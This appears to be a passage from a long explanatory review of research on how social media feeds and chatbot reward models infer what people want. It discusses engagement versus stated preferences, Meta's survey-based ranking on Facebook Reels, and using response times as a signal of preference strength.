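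Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* summarises the study as finding that people engage more with posts they disagree with. The correlations support this at most for replies, and that evidence is thin because only about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 usable reactions, which came from 149 people, were replies. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the proposed loop with an experiment. The difference between the parties could also arise because posts expressing Republican values attract more engagement on X in general.

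X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has since supported part of the explanation. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said that predicting replies had been the biggest reason people saw posts meant to enrage them, and that the company had known this. He also said that X had recently given predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut the enraging posts by an order of magnitude. He gave no data, but he was in a position to know, and the admission was unflattering to the company.

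People may want to see posts that don't match their values. Someone may care most about protecting nature and still come to X for jokes. Unlike Milli and colleagues, Epstein and colleagues didn't ask people whether they wanted each post, so their correlations show that the feed departs from people's values, but not how much people mind.

### Ranking posts by values

If a language model can label the values in a post, a feed can use those labels to rank posts. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. Users give each of the 19 values a weight, which can be negative, and the software moves posts up or down according to the values they express. In one experiment, the weights came from a questionnaire. In another, people set the weights with controls and watched their own X feed change. The experiments had 141 and 250 participants.

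The researchers then showed people the re-ranked feed and the original, both unlabelled, and asked which was which. People could tell, though it became harder as they adjusted more values at once. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average agreement with X's own order was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, the two feeds put a pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time.

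Shuffling the posts at random would also have given a figure close to 0, so the low agreement alone doesn't show that the new feeds were better. People did recognise the new feeds, which shows that the weights had a visible effect, but this doesn't show that they preferred them or would still prefer them after a month. Ranking by values could also produce an echo effect. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed containing only a person's own values would be "a very scary and dark reality", although he suspects that many people care about seeing a range of views.

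### Ten coins and one minute

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* provides some evidence for Epstein's guess. It compared the posts that young adults engaged with to how they divided ten coins among kinds of content. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but didn't engage more with the high-quality sources.

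In interviews, participants then picked posts from a set of 15 and ranked them for one of three invented users, such as a young conservative. Their rankings resembled a ranking by engagement less than random orders did. However, their feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement ranking, so the echo effect that Milli and colleagues found did not appear. Some reasons for this have little to do with what people want for themselves. The participants were choosing for someone else, and the researchers had given them a politically mixed set of posts.

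The study analysed only 20 people. The researchers had left out four others whose coins matched their behaviour, because they wanted to interview people about the gap between the two, not to prove that it exists. The result therefore doesn't show how common the gap is. Counting those who later dropped out, 34 of the 38 people checked had a gap, but the researchers' limit of one coin for low-quality news made a gap easy to find. An even split of ten coins among eight posts is 1.25 each, so a person who gave one coin had hardly rejected the category.

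The two tasks also encouraged different answers. Participants had one minute to scroll through the feed and were told to react instinctively, while they used the coins to describe their ideal feed. Their written survey answers illustrate the gap better. One participant had liked a single post about a conspiracy theory and then got many unwanted posts like it.

### Why words and behaviour differ

The gap has three plausible explanations. Engagement may be a poor measure of what people want, because they also reply or linger for other reasons. People may misreport what they want, for example by claiming to want more serious news than they do. Or they may sincerely want both what they engage with and what they say they want, even though the two conflict.

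Replies are the clearest case of misreading. A person who argues with a stranger may not want, even impulsively, to encounter more people like him. If so, the platform can reduce the problem by weighing replies differently. According to Bier, X did this by giving more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts. Likes and reposts seem to need much less correction, since they mostly agree with people's values.

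The possibility that people misreport themselves is harder to test. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) approaches it by comparing hasty behaviour with more deliberate behaviour. In a laboratory experiment, 981 people chose films supposedly recommended by strangers, whose names suggested their race and gender. People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone like themselves. For people in a hurry, the difference was 3.1 points. This suggests that part of the bias comes from haste rather than a settled preference. But in a second experiment with 753 white men, the bias was small and not statistically significant in either condition, and was slightly smaller for those in a hurry.

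The same researchers then asked 662 American Facebook users to rate how much they wanted to see posts from their friends, and noted where the News Feed had ranked each post. Among posts that users wanted equally, the feed ranked those from friends of the user's own race higher. The researchers found no such bias in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people say they consider more carefully than posts. In India they found the same pattern with Hindus and Muslims.

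One objection is that people hide their racial preferences when asked, so the feed was right about them and their answers were wrong. Agan and colleagues reply that none of the 50 participants they asked about the study's purpose mentioned race. They also argue that people would have had just as much reason to hide their preferences when judging suggested friends. The second argument is weak because, for suggested friends, they asked how familiar the person was, not how much the user wanted to see them, and people have less reason to pretend about familiarity.

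Going by stated preferences would have reduced the advantage of people's own group on Facebook, but it increased that advantage on Twitter. Milli and colleagues suggest that people favour their own race or religion partly by reflex, but favour their own political side on reflection as well. If so, giving people time to think would make a feed less biased by race without making it more politically balanced. But the contrast also fits with people misreporting their preferences. Many people would be embarrassed to say they would rather not see posts from Black friends, but few are embarrassed to say it about their political opponents. The two audits don't show which explanation is right, and they also differ in platform, year and the question asked.

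The best evidence that people have two real but conflicting wants comes from an experiment with 6,488 people in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first asked 898 other people how much they "actually" wanted to read various articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained one model on each kind of answer and used the models to recommend an article to each of the 6,488 participants. The "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, and the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips.

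For 2,504 participants, the two models would have recommended different articles. These participants could read the recommended article or take a random one, and afterwards everyone read the recommended article and rated it:

| Outcome | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
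| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People enjoyed the more clickable articles more and felt better off after the "ideal" ones, which suggests that clicks didn't simply misread them and that their ideals weren't mere posturing. The experiment also shows that people can report their temptations when asked, since both models learned from what people said, and the one trained on what they "actually" wanted was better at getting clicks. Some of the gap between stated and revealed preferences may therefore come from the difference between asking people what they ideally want and asking what they actually want. A survey that asks only about ideals will miss temptations that people could have reported.

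Participants may still have been posturing, because all of these outcomes except the choice of article are also self-reports. Someone who claims to want financial advice may also claim to have benefited from it. Participants said they would pay slightly more for the "ideal" service, but they didn't have to pay. The experiment also tested only a single article, so it can't show which service people would still be using a year later.

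If both wants are real, it isn't obvious that the reflective one should always take priority, as it does in the model with the chips. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues describe someone who can't resist Doritos, so keeps only a few small bags at home. A pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats would replace them with large bags, but this person doesn't want an empty shelf either. The equivalent for a feed would be some celebrity gossip, in an amount the user has chosen.

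All these comparisons also treat what people say they want as fixed, although the feed may have influenced it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports that there were nearly 5,000 participants and that moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The experiment did not measure which posts people wanted, but someone whose opinions have shifted may sincerely ask for more conservative posts. A survey taken afterwards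 would then show that her feed matches her stated preferences.

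## How Facebook Reels used survey answers to correct watch time

Milli and colleagues could rank tweets by what people said they wanted because each participant had rated every tweet in a small pool. A video app can't ask users about every video it might show. Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video app, shows a question on about 0.5% of video views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of those questions, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). The app therefore gets at most about one answer for every 10,000 views.

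In January 2026 Meta described how it uses similarly scarce survey answers on Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos. Meta still records watch time, likes and shares, but now uses the answers to help interpret them.

### From a few answers to everyone's feed

Meta asks viewers in a random share of viewing sessions a single question: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta collects thousands of answers a day. It weights the answers to correct for uneven sampling and for people who don't reply. It then converts each answer to a yes or a no, partly to reduce the noise in how people use the scale.

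Next, Meta trains a small model to predict the yes-or-no answer. The main ranking model already predicts what a user will do with a video, such as how long she will watch it and whether she will like it. The small model takes these predictions as inputs, together with information about the user's behaviour and the video.

Suppose the main model predicts that a woman will watch a clip of a street fight for a long time but won't like or share it, and that she will watch a clip about baking bread for less time but may well like it. Ranking by watch time would put the fight first. But if surveyed viewers who showed the first pattern mostly said the video didn't match their interests, and those who showed the second mostly said it did, the small model will rate the bread clip higher. It can do this even if she has never answered a survey.

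Meta uses the small model's scores at two stages. In the final ranking, videos with high scores get a modest boost and videos with low scores move down. Earlier, when the software picks candidates from all the available videos, the scores help it build a profile of each person's interests and find niche videos that fit.

The survey model supplements the older predictions. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a user-facing page updated in June 2026, lists ten significant predictions behind the feed. Most are about watching, clicking or liking, and none is a predicted survey answer. The list isn't complete, so Meta may well still use the survey model, but predictions of behaviour clearly remain central.

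### Working back to the base rate

Meta compared the new model with the rule of thumb it had previously used to infer people's interests, and scored both against survey answers:

| Measure | Old rule | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Meta doesn't give the base rate, which here is the share of videos that really matched the viewer's interests. But the three measures determine it, if they all come from the same test set. Call the base rate *b*, the precision *P* and the recall *R*. A model makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some matches, which make up *b*(1 − *R*) of all videos, and it wrongly flags some other videos, which make up *bR*(1/*P* − 1). Together these must equal 1 minus the accuracy, so:

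*b* = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2*R* + *R*/*P*)

This gives 0.405/1.032, or 39.2%, for the old rule and 0.285/0.724, or 39.4%, for the new model. Meta did not publish these percentages, which are calculated from its figures, but their close agreement suggests that the assumption of a single test set is right.

If about 39% of the videos were matches, a program that always guessed "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule's 59.5%. Picking videos at random would have given a precision of 39%, compared with 48% for the old rule and 63% for the new model. In 1,000 videos with 393 matches, the old rule would have flagged 369 videos, 178 of them correctly. The new model would have flagged 411 videos, 260 of them correctly, and missed 133 matches.

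Social Media Today reported that Meta's alignment with users' interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%, but the first figure is the old rule's precision and the second is the new model's accuracy. Precision rose by about 15 percentage points and accuracy by 12.

The base rate also depends on which of the five answers Meta counted as a yes, and Meta doesn't specify this in its account. If only a 4 or a 5 counted, viewers may have found many of the other 61% of videos moderately interesting.

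### The test on ten million users

Meta then tried the model in a live experiment with over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says retention (how many users keep coming back) also improved, but its announcement gives no figure.

Meta chose which measures to publish, and it had trained the model to predict the same kind of survey rating that then improved. The result still adds to the evidence from the offline scores, because a model can predict survey answers well without improving anyone's feed. In this case, people saw different videos and rated them more highly.

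The rise in engagement is harder to interpret. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people may stay longer because the content is better or because it is more moreish, meaning harder to stop watching. Ratings and engagement rose together on Reels, which favours the first explanation, but Meta can't tell from a rating of one video whether someone is glad to have watched fifty.

Kuaishou got smaller gains from a similar system. Its engineers gave the survey answers a separate branch of the ranking model, because the far more plentiful clicks and watch times would otherwise outweigh them. They then adjusted the main ranking with direct preference optimization, a method from chatbot training that teaches a model to score a preferred item above a less preferred one. In seven-day tests in two parts of the app, "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%, while watch time rose by about half a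 percent in both.

### Engagement and satisfaction before Reels

Watch time was itself once introduced as a correction, to ranking by clicks. Cunningham and colleagues recount that YouTube ranked videos to maximise clicks alone until 2012, when it began to count watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but YouTube reported that retention rose in the long term.

Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) compared explicit and implicit feedback more directly in *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, a field experiment on the film recommendation site MovieLens. They randomly assigned 1,508 volunteers to one of six recommenders and followed each person for a month. One recommender predicted the ratings people would give films. Another predicted positive actions, such as opening a film's details, adding it to a wish list or rating it at least four stars. A third combined both predictions.

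| Recommender | Front-page views per user | Further pages browsed per user | Front-page views with a positive action | Front-page views with a negative action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 9.6 | 41.8 | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Actions | 13.1 | 72.6 | 14.7% | 5.2% |
| Both | 14.1 | 48.4 | 13.3% | 4.9% |

People using the action-based recommender did more of everything, including giving low ratings and clicking "not interested", but their overall satisfaction was not significantly different. Across the experiment, people who browsed more pages tended to be less satisfied, perhaps because they were struggling to find a film. By that standard, the combined recommender did best, since it kept most of the extra positive actions without a significant increase in browsing. But each survey question got only about 60 responses per recommender, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference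 in satisfaction.

Zhao and colleagues also built a recommender designed to make people return within a week. It didn't significantly increase their visits, and users tended to find its suggestions less accurate and less attractive than those of the ratings-based recommender. The design may explain these results more than the goal does, because the software had to learn from past data which recommendations had preceded a return visit.

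By the time of the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, five of the seven platforms used surveys about individual posts or videos. Facebook had tried predicting whether people would call a political post worth their time. In a 15-day test in 2020, using this prediction in ranking cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, though others were not, and the review found no clear public evidence on this.

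Survey-based ranking is still "far from pervasive", according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary based partly on conversations with platform designers. Surveys take more work than recording clicks, the answers can be inconsistent, and frequent questions annoy people.

### A question about coming back

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence on retention. The researchers, all from Meta, showed users of a large social media platform a video and asked how likely they were to return "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. Other users answered either the question about matching interests or one about whether the video had been worth their time.

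The researchers then predicted who would come back and watch videos the next day. Their basic model already used data including four weeks of past activity, what the person had done that day and how they had reacted to the video. Adding the survey answer about returning raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. It also raised the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random person who returned above a random person who didn't, from 0.83 to 0.86. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't depend on the share of people who returned.

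The answers were most useful for people with little recorded activity, for whom the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.70. In this group, answering "very likely" was a stronger sign of return than any like, share or comment. How active someone had been that day was still the best predictor.

Asking people whether a video matched their interests, as Meta does on Reels, did not significantly improve the forecast. Neither did asking whether the video had been worth their time.

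Bakhshi and colleagues next trained a simple model to predict how any user would answer the question about returning for any video. Videos were boosted if the predicted probability of a positive answer was above 0.76, demoted if it was below 0.38, and otherwise left where they were. The researchers set the upper limit so that about 80% of boosts would be correct, but they accepted 60% for demotions.

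In a 14-day experiment, visits per user rose by 0.03%, or about three extra visits for every 10,000, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. The share of content that users reported fell by 1.4%, and "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6%. Using the predicted answers therefore seems to have done more to remove videos people disliked than to bring people back.

### Who answers

Surveys reach a random sample of viewers, but some viewers are more likely to answer than others. Bakhshi and colleagues corrected for this with weights based on age, region, time on the platform and activity. Such weights work if, within each group, people who answer resemble people who don't. They wouldn't correct the results if annoyed viewers were more likely to dismiss the question than equally active viewers of the same age.

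At TikTok, Yu and colleagues' weighting raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.855 among the quarter of users least likely to answer the satisfaction survey, though this increase was measured only on those who did answer.

The timing of the question also matters. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so people who skip a video immediately cannot say they disliked it. Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this by asking about skipped videos too. Meta acknowledges that it still has to reduce bias in how it samples people and delivers the Reels survey, and that the model works less well for people with little recorded activity.

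Li and colleagues checked Kuaishou's survey against engagement data. People engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with the others, which suggests that they weren't answering at random. But this agreement can't show that the survey corrects errors in engagement data, because where engagement is misleading, accurate survey answers should disagree with it.

### Benefit or habit

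Companies care about whether users return, and many treat returning as a sign that users benefit. Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the workshop review, argues in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that people who keep coming back to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it.

This is a reasonable argument against treating all use as addiction, but people can get something out of an app and still wish they used it half as much. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) gives the example of a student putting off studying for an important exam. The most helpful feed might show her nothing tempting, or nothing at all, so that she goes back to her books. A platform that measures success by return visits would count this as a failure.

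The question about returning doesn't solve this problem, because it asks people whether they will return, not whether they are glad to. Someone who opens the app every night out of habit can honestly answer "very likely". The other two questions come closer to measuring benefit, but they didn't improve the forecast. Bakhshi and colleagues see this as a strength of their own question. It could also mean that people return for reasons that have little to do with whether the videos are worth their time. Or a single video may be too small a part of anyone's experience to affect whether they return the next day.

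Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day visits and a 14-day test don't establish long-term value for users. Longer experiments would help, especially if they included surveys of what people thought of the time they had spent. But most platforms don't keep a comparison group for longer than three months, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

### Whether a predicted answer counts as asking

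Most people who see a Reels video because the survey model promoted it have not answered the survey question about that video. Stray told Hendrix that predicting a survey answer uses the same technology as predicting a click. The software just predicts a different response, and a well-worded question can capture things that a click can't.

The survey answers improve the model's inferences, but it still interprets a person's behaviour by what similar behaviour meant for the people who answered. That will often be right, but the model may wrongly classify someone who loves slow documentaries and never presses "like" as bored, and she has no chance to correct it. Meta also has more direct methods. Bell (2026), in *Don't like your Facebook feed?*, reports that the company wants Facebook users to tell it what they would rather see.

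Bakhshi and colleagues found that people's survey answers overlapped very little with their likes, comments and other engagement, which they present as evidence that the survey adds new information. But a model that predicts the answers largely from engagement can recover only part of that information.

In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured how much a person's own answer adds to a prediction. In 2023 and 2024, MovieLens asked its members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. The members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger models that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. Adding a member's forecast for a film to all the information available to the models reduced the squared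 error by 26%. The member's earlier forecasts about other films could not replace that forecast.

People might have just repeated their forecasts when they rated the films. To check this, the researchers looked at films that members had rated years earlier but later reported as unseen. The forecasts couldn't have influenced those old ratings, yet the two still had a correlation of 0.67.

This is good evidence that people know things about their own taste that a model trained on past ratings doesn't capture. However, members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts, and the 551 cases come only from people who answered and then rated the film. The advantage was also less clear for ranking, which is what a feed needs. When a member later rated two films differently, the member's forecasts had put them in the right order 72% of the time, compared with 64% to 67% for the stronger models, but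 this difference was not statistically significant. It may be reasonable to ask people for a forecast when they are choosing a film for the evening, but it isn't practical to ask about every clip in a feed that shows a new one every few seconds.

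## What the time taken to choose reveals

When people answer a question, software can also record how long they took. Someone offered an apple or an orange may take the apple at once or hesitate for ten seconds first, and the quick choice suggests a stronger preference. A long wait suggests that the person sees little difference between the options, unlike a long time spent on a video, which feeds count in the video's favour.

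AI developers can use this information when they train chatbots with reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer. Each choice shows which answer the person preferred, but not how strongly. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, illustrate why strength matters with a system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much better the good outcome is than the mediocre one.

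### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often describe quick decisions with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice between A and B as a gradual build-up of evidence. The total starts at zero and moves partly at random, but on average it drifts at a rate *v*, the value of A to that person minus the value of B. She chooses A when the total reaches +*b* and B when it reaches −*b*. A more cautious person has a larger *b*, so she needs more evidence before she decides.

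If *v* is large, the total heads almost straight for one boundary, so the choice is quick and nearly always the same. If *v* is close to zero, the total wanders, and the choice is slow and could go either way. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, give formulas for both effects:

Chance of choosing A = 1/(1 + exp(−2*bv*))

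Mean time = (*b*/*v*) · tanh(*bv*)

When *v* is positive, A is the better option for this person, and the first formula gives her chance of choosing it. In the second, tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as *bv* grows. The mean time reaches its maximum, *b*², when she is indifferent. The mean time is the same for *v* and −*v*, so timing alone can show how strong her preference is but not which option she prefers.

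Timing helps most when preferences are strong. Suppose *b* is 1. Someone with a *v* of 3 picks the worse option about 25 times in 10,000, and someone with a *v* of 4 about 3 times. It would take thousands of choices to tell these two people apart by what they chose alone, but their mean decision times are 0.33 and 0.25.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Choices can also be misleading when people disagree. Suppose that 70% of a population mildly prefers A and 30% strongly prefers B, with *b* again equal to 1 for everyone:

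| Group | Share | *v* | Chance of choosing A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefers A | 70% | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Strongly prefers B | 30% | −3 | 0.2% | 0.33 |

A wins about 62% of the choices, but the average of *v* is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3), or −0.2, which favours B. The standard method for training reward models, the Bradley–Terry model, uses the same choice formula but assumes that everyone has the same *v*. It would estimate *v* at about +0.24, because a population in which everyone preferred A by that amount would also choose it 62% of the time. Collecting more choices wouldn't correct the error, but measuring the times would, because people in that uniform population would take 0.98 on average, compared with 0.63 in the divided one.

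Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times are enough to recover the average preference, even if everyone is anonymous and chooses only once. The proof assumes that everyone follows the drift-diffusion model with the same boundary. The estimate converges to the true average as the number of people grows.

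The method scores each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1, multiplies each score by a weight that depends on the time taken, and averages the results. With *b* = 1, a choice made after 0.2 units of time has a weight of 4, one made after 0.5 has a weight of about 1, and one made after 2 has a weight of 0.004. In the example, people who mildly prefer A choose it 76 percentage points more often than B, and their weights average 1.31. Multiplying 0.76 by 1.31 gives 1, their true *v*. The same calculation gives −3 for people who strongly prefer B, whose weights average 3.01. The result for the whole population is −0.2.

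The researchers must also estimate *b*. They can't do this from choices alone, because the choice formula depends only on *b* times *v*. A cautious population with weak preferences would make the same choices as a hasty one with strong preferences. The quickest responses distinguish the two, since very quick choices are rare when the boundary is distant. Echenique and colleagues therefore average exp(−λ*t*) over the response times *t*, using a large λ so that the quickest ones dominate. They show that −log(average)/√(2λ) approaches *b* as λ and the number of responses grow together at suitable rates, and then refine this estimate by comparing two values of λ.

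A majority prefers A, and an election would choose it. The average is a reason to choose B only if strong preferences should count for more than weak ones, and if a *v* of 3 means the same in one person as in another. Echenique and colleagues openly adopt this utilitarian aim. Their method can compare people because the shared boundary puts them on a common scale.

### Money now or later

Echenique and colleagues tested their method on an earlier experiment in which people chose between an amount from $0.50 to $9.50 today and $10 after a delay of a day to a year. The data contained 13,793 choices by 98 people. Nobody knows these people's true average preference, so the researchers first used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to money and to delay, and averaged the results. They then sampled up to 5,000 choices at random, ignored who had made them, and tried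 to recover the same average.

The measure of success was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction. With response times the method reached about 0.998, while choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Both estimates were close to the target, about 3.6 and 6.5 degrees off, so the gain was small. The target also came from a model that used only choices, so the test suggests that times can partly make up for not knowing who made which choice, but not that they add information beyond what many choices by the same person would give.

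In the 2025 paper, Echenique and colleagues used the same experiment to train a separate model for each of 100 participants on 100 choices, then predicted that person's remaining 40 or so. The models mispredicted 6.3% of choices with response times and 7.5% without, or about 2.5 and 3 choices out of 40. Adding response times also made nearly 90% of participants look more patient. The researchers consider these estimates more credible because they predict better, but an improvement of about half a choice per person is weak evidence of how patient someone is.

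### Reward models trained on timed choices

When people with the same preferences answer the same question, dividing their average choice (counting A as 1 and B as −1) by their average time gives *v*/*b*. Training data for reward models usually contains each question only once or a few times, so a second model has to predict the average time, and its errors distort the result. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) designed a loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) that is much less sensitive to small errors in the predicted times. These errors affect the result only through their squares and their products with other errors.

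Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for simple reward models, the error when learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences, but only polynomially when the loss includes response times. Training with their loss also worked better than training on choices alone in every experiment, including one with pairs of AI-generated pictures. But they simulated all the response times with the drift-diffusion model, and for the pictures they simulated the choices too. The experiments therefore show that the method works if people decide as the model describes, but they don't test whether people do.

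The method also assumes that people agree, except for differences recorded in the data. For the divided population above, dividing the average choice by the average time gives about +0.37, which is further from the true −0.2 than the estimate from choices alone. Response times can make an estimate worse if the method ignores disagreement.

ResponseRank needs weaker assumptions. Kaufmann and colleagues use only the order of the times, and only within groups where times are comparable, such as choices by one person. Suppose an annotator (someone paid to compare answers) decides one comparison in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3. Training then pushes the reward model to give the first winner a larger lead over its rival than the second winner has, and to make both leads positive. If the leads are *s*₁ and *s*₂, it does this by maximising:

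exp(*s*₁)/(exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + 1) × exp(*s*₂)/(exp(*s*₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a lead of zero, which always comes last. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

On small simulated datasets, ResponseRank needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match a model trained on all the choices. Its advantage was smallest when the times came from the drift-diffusion model, where it predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on choices alone. Ranking all the times together, ignoring that some simulated annotators were slower than others, reduced accuracy to 69.9%.

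The researchers then turned to MultiPref, a real dataset in which 227 annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers, with four annotators judging each pair. They trained reward models with different signals of strength and scored them on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well reward models judge answers:

| Signal of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (choices alone) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
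| Response time | 47.2 |
| Annotator's own statement ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

Response times did no better than a random order, and both did worse than using choices alone, without any signal of preference strength. Asking annotators how strongly they preferred their choice worked better than timing them, though its small advantage over choices alone was not statistically significant. Agreement between annotators worked best, but it requires asking several people about the same pair.

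This is the most relevant test for chatbots, and its result counts against using the time taken to choose. But the recorded time also included rating how strong the preference was, judging the answers in several categories and giving reasons. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a simpler task.

### What else takes time

The most obvious problem is that the time taken to choose includes time spent reading. In MultiPref, an annotator's time had a typical correlation of 0.47 with the length of the texts, but the correlation between time and agreement was only −0.05 across all annotators. Comparing each annotator only with themselves strengthened it slightly, to −0.08. Also comparing only texts of similar length weakened it again, which suggests that part of this weak signal came from length, since people agreed slightly less about long texts.

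Even a fixed reading time can cause large errors. If everyone in the divided population needed another 0.5 units to read the options, the mean times would rise from 0.76 and 0.33 to 1.26 and 0.83. With *b* still set to 1, the estimate of *v* from a mean of 0.83 would be about 0.8 instead of 3, and a mean of 1.26 would be too long to fit the model, even for complete indifference. Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate and subtract a fixed delay, but leave delays that vary at random between people to future research. For chatbot answers, they suggest including text length in the model.

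The money experiment may show signs of the same problem. About 95% of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, but by the model's own formulas only about 70% to 85% should have. Real times therefore varied less than the model predicts, as they would if each included a roughly constant reading time. The 2025 paper presents the 95% figure as evidence of accurate prediction.

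Distraction makes a strong preference look weak. If someone's phone rings just before she chooses, the software will give her choice almost no weight because it took so long, although she may have decided at once. Software can discard very long times, but a short interruption looks just like hesitation.

Confusion can distort the result in either direction. A person who struggles to understand the options takes a long time even if she strongly prefers one of them, while someone who gives up and clicks at random can look decisive. The second error is more dangerous because, with *b* = 1, a click after 0.05 units of time has a weight of about 19, so one careless person can outweigh many careful ones. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect something similar in MultiPref, where annotators who were always fast may simply have done worse work.

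Differences in caution are harder to correct for. Someone with a boundary of 0.61 and a *v* of −1 takes 0.33 units of time on average, the same as the people in the example who strongly prefer B and have a boundary of 1. A single anonymous choice can't distinguish them, though repeated choices would, because the hasty person picks her preferred option only 77% of the time and the others almost always pick theirs. Echenique and colleagues prove that, if boundaries vary, their basic estimate of *b* converges to the lowest boundary in the population, so the method would give too little weight to careful people's choices. The researchers propose estimating a separate boundary for each known group, such as people doing the same task, but this doesn't help with differences within a group.

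People may also be more cautious when more is at stake. A person may want far more evidence before choosing between two medical treatments than between two snacks, and so take longer even if her preference is equally strong. Treating her slowness as indifference would underestimate her preferences in the decisions that matter most to her.

### Agreeing to choose and agreeing to be timed

In all these studies, people still state which option they prefer, and timing only adds an estimate of how strongly they prefer it. This is a safer use of passive signals than inferring a preference from viewing time alone, because developers can ignore the timing if it is worthless and keep the answers. Since the method depends on those answers, it can't replace asking people or provide information about those who never answer.

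Echenique and colleagues describe response times as "essentially free to record", but they can reveal more than the person being timed agreed to share. A shopper who says which of two coats she prefers has agreed to reveal her choice. If she answers instantly, she may also reveal that she would pay much more for that coat than for the other, which a seller could use against her. She could have declined to say how strong her preference was, but she can't choose without taking some amount of time that the seller can measure.

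Agreeing to choose therefore doesn't by itself mean agreeing to be timed. The same problem arises with other secondary signals, such as the mouse data that some researchers use to train reward models. How the times are used also matters, because averaging anonymous times to learn what a population wants exposes each person less than storing their times in a personal profile. The 2026 method needs no names or identifiers, but ResponseRank works best when it can link each annotator's choices.

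Telling people that their answers are timed would respect their choice, but anyone who knew that quick answers counted for more would have a reason to hurry. The signal is probably most reliable when people don't think about it, which gives developers a reason not to mention it. Asking people to mark their preference as slight or clear avoids the secrecy, although they could exaggerate that too.

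## Mouse movement and gaze as ratings of chatbot answers

Participants in the timing experiments had to choose between two options, but chatbot users usually get a single answer and can ignore the feedback buttons below it. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that 1–3% of users press such buttons and that these users often hold extreme opinions. They took the figure from a 2024 blog post, so it is only a rough guide.

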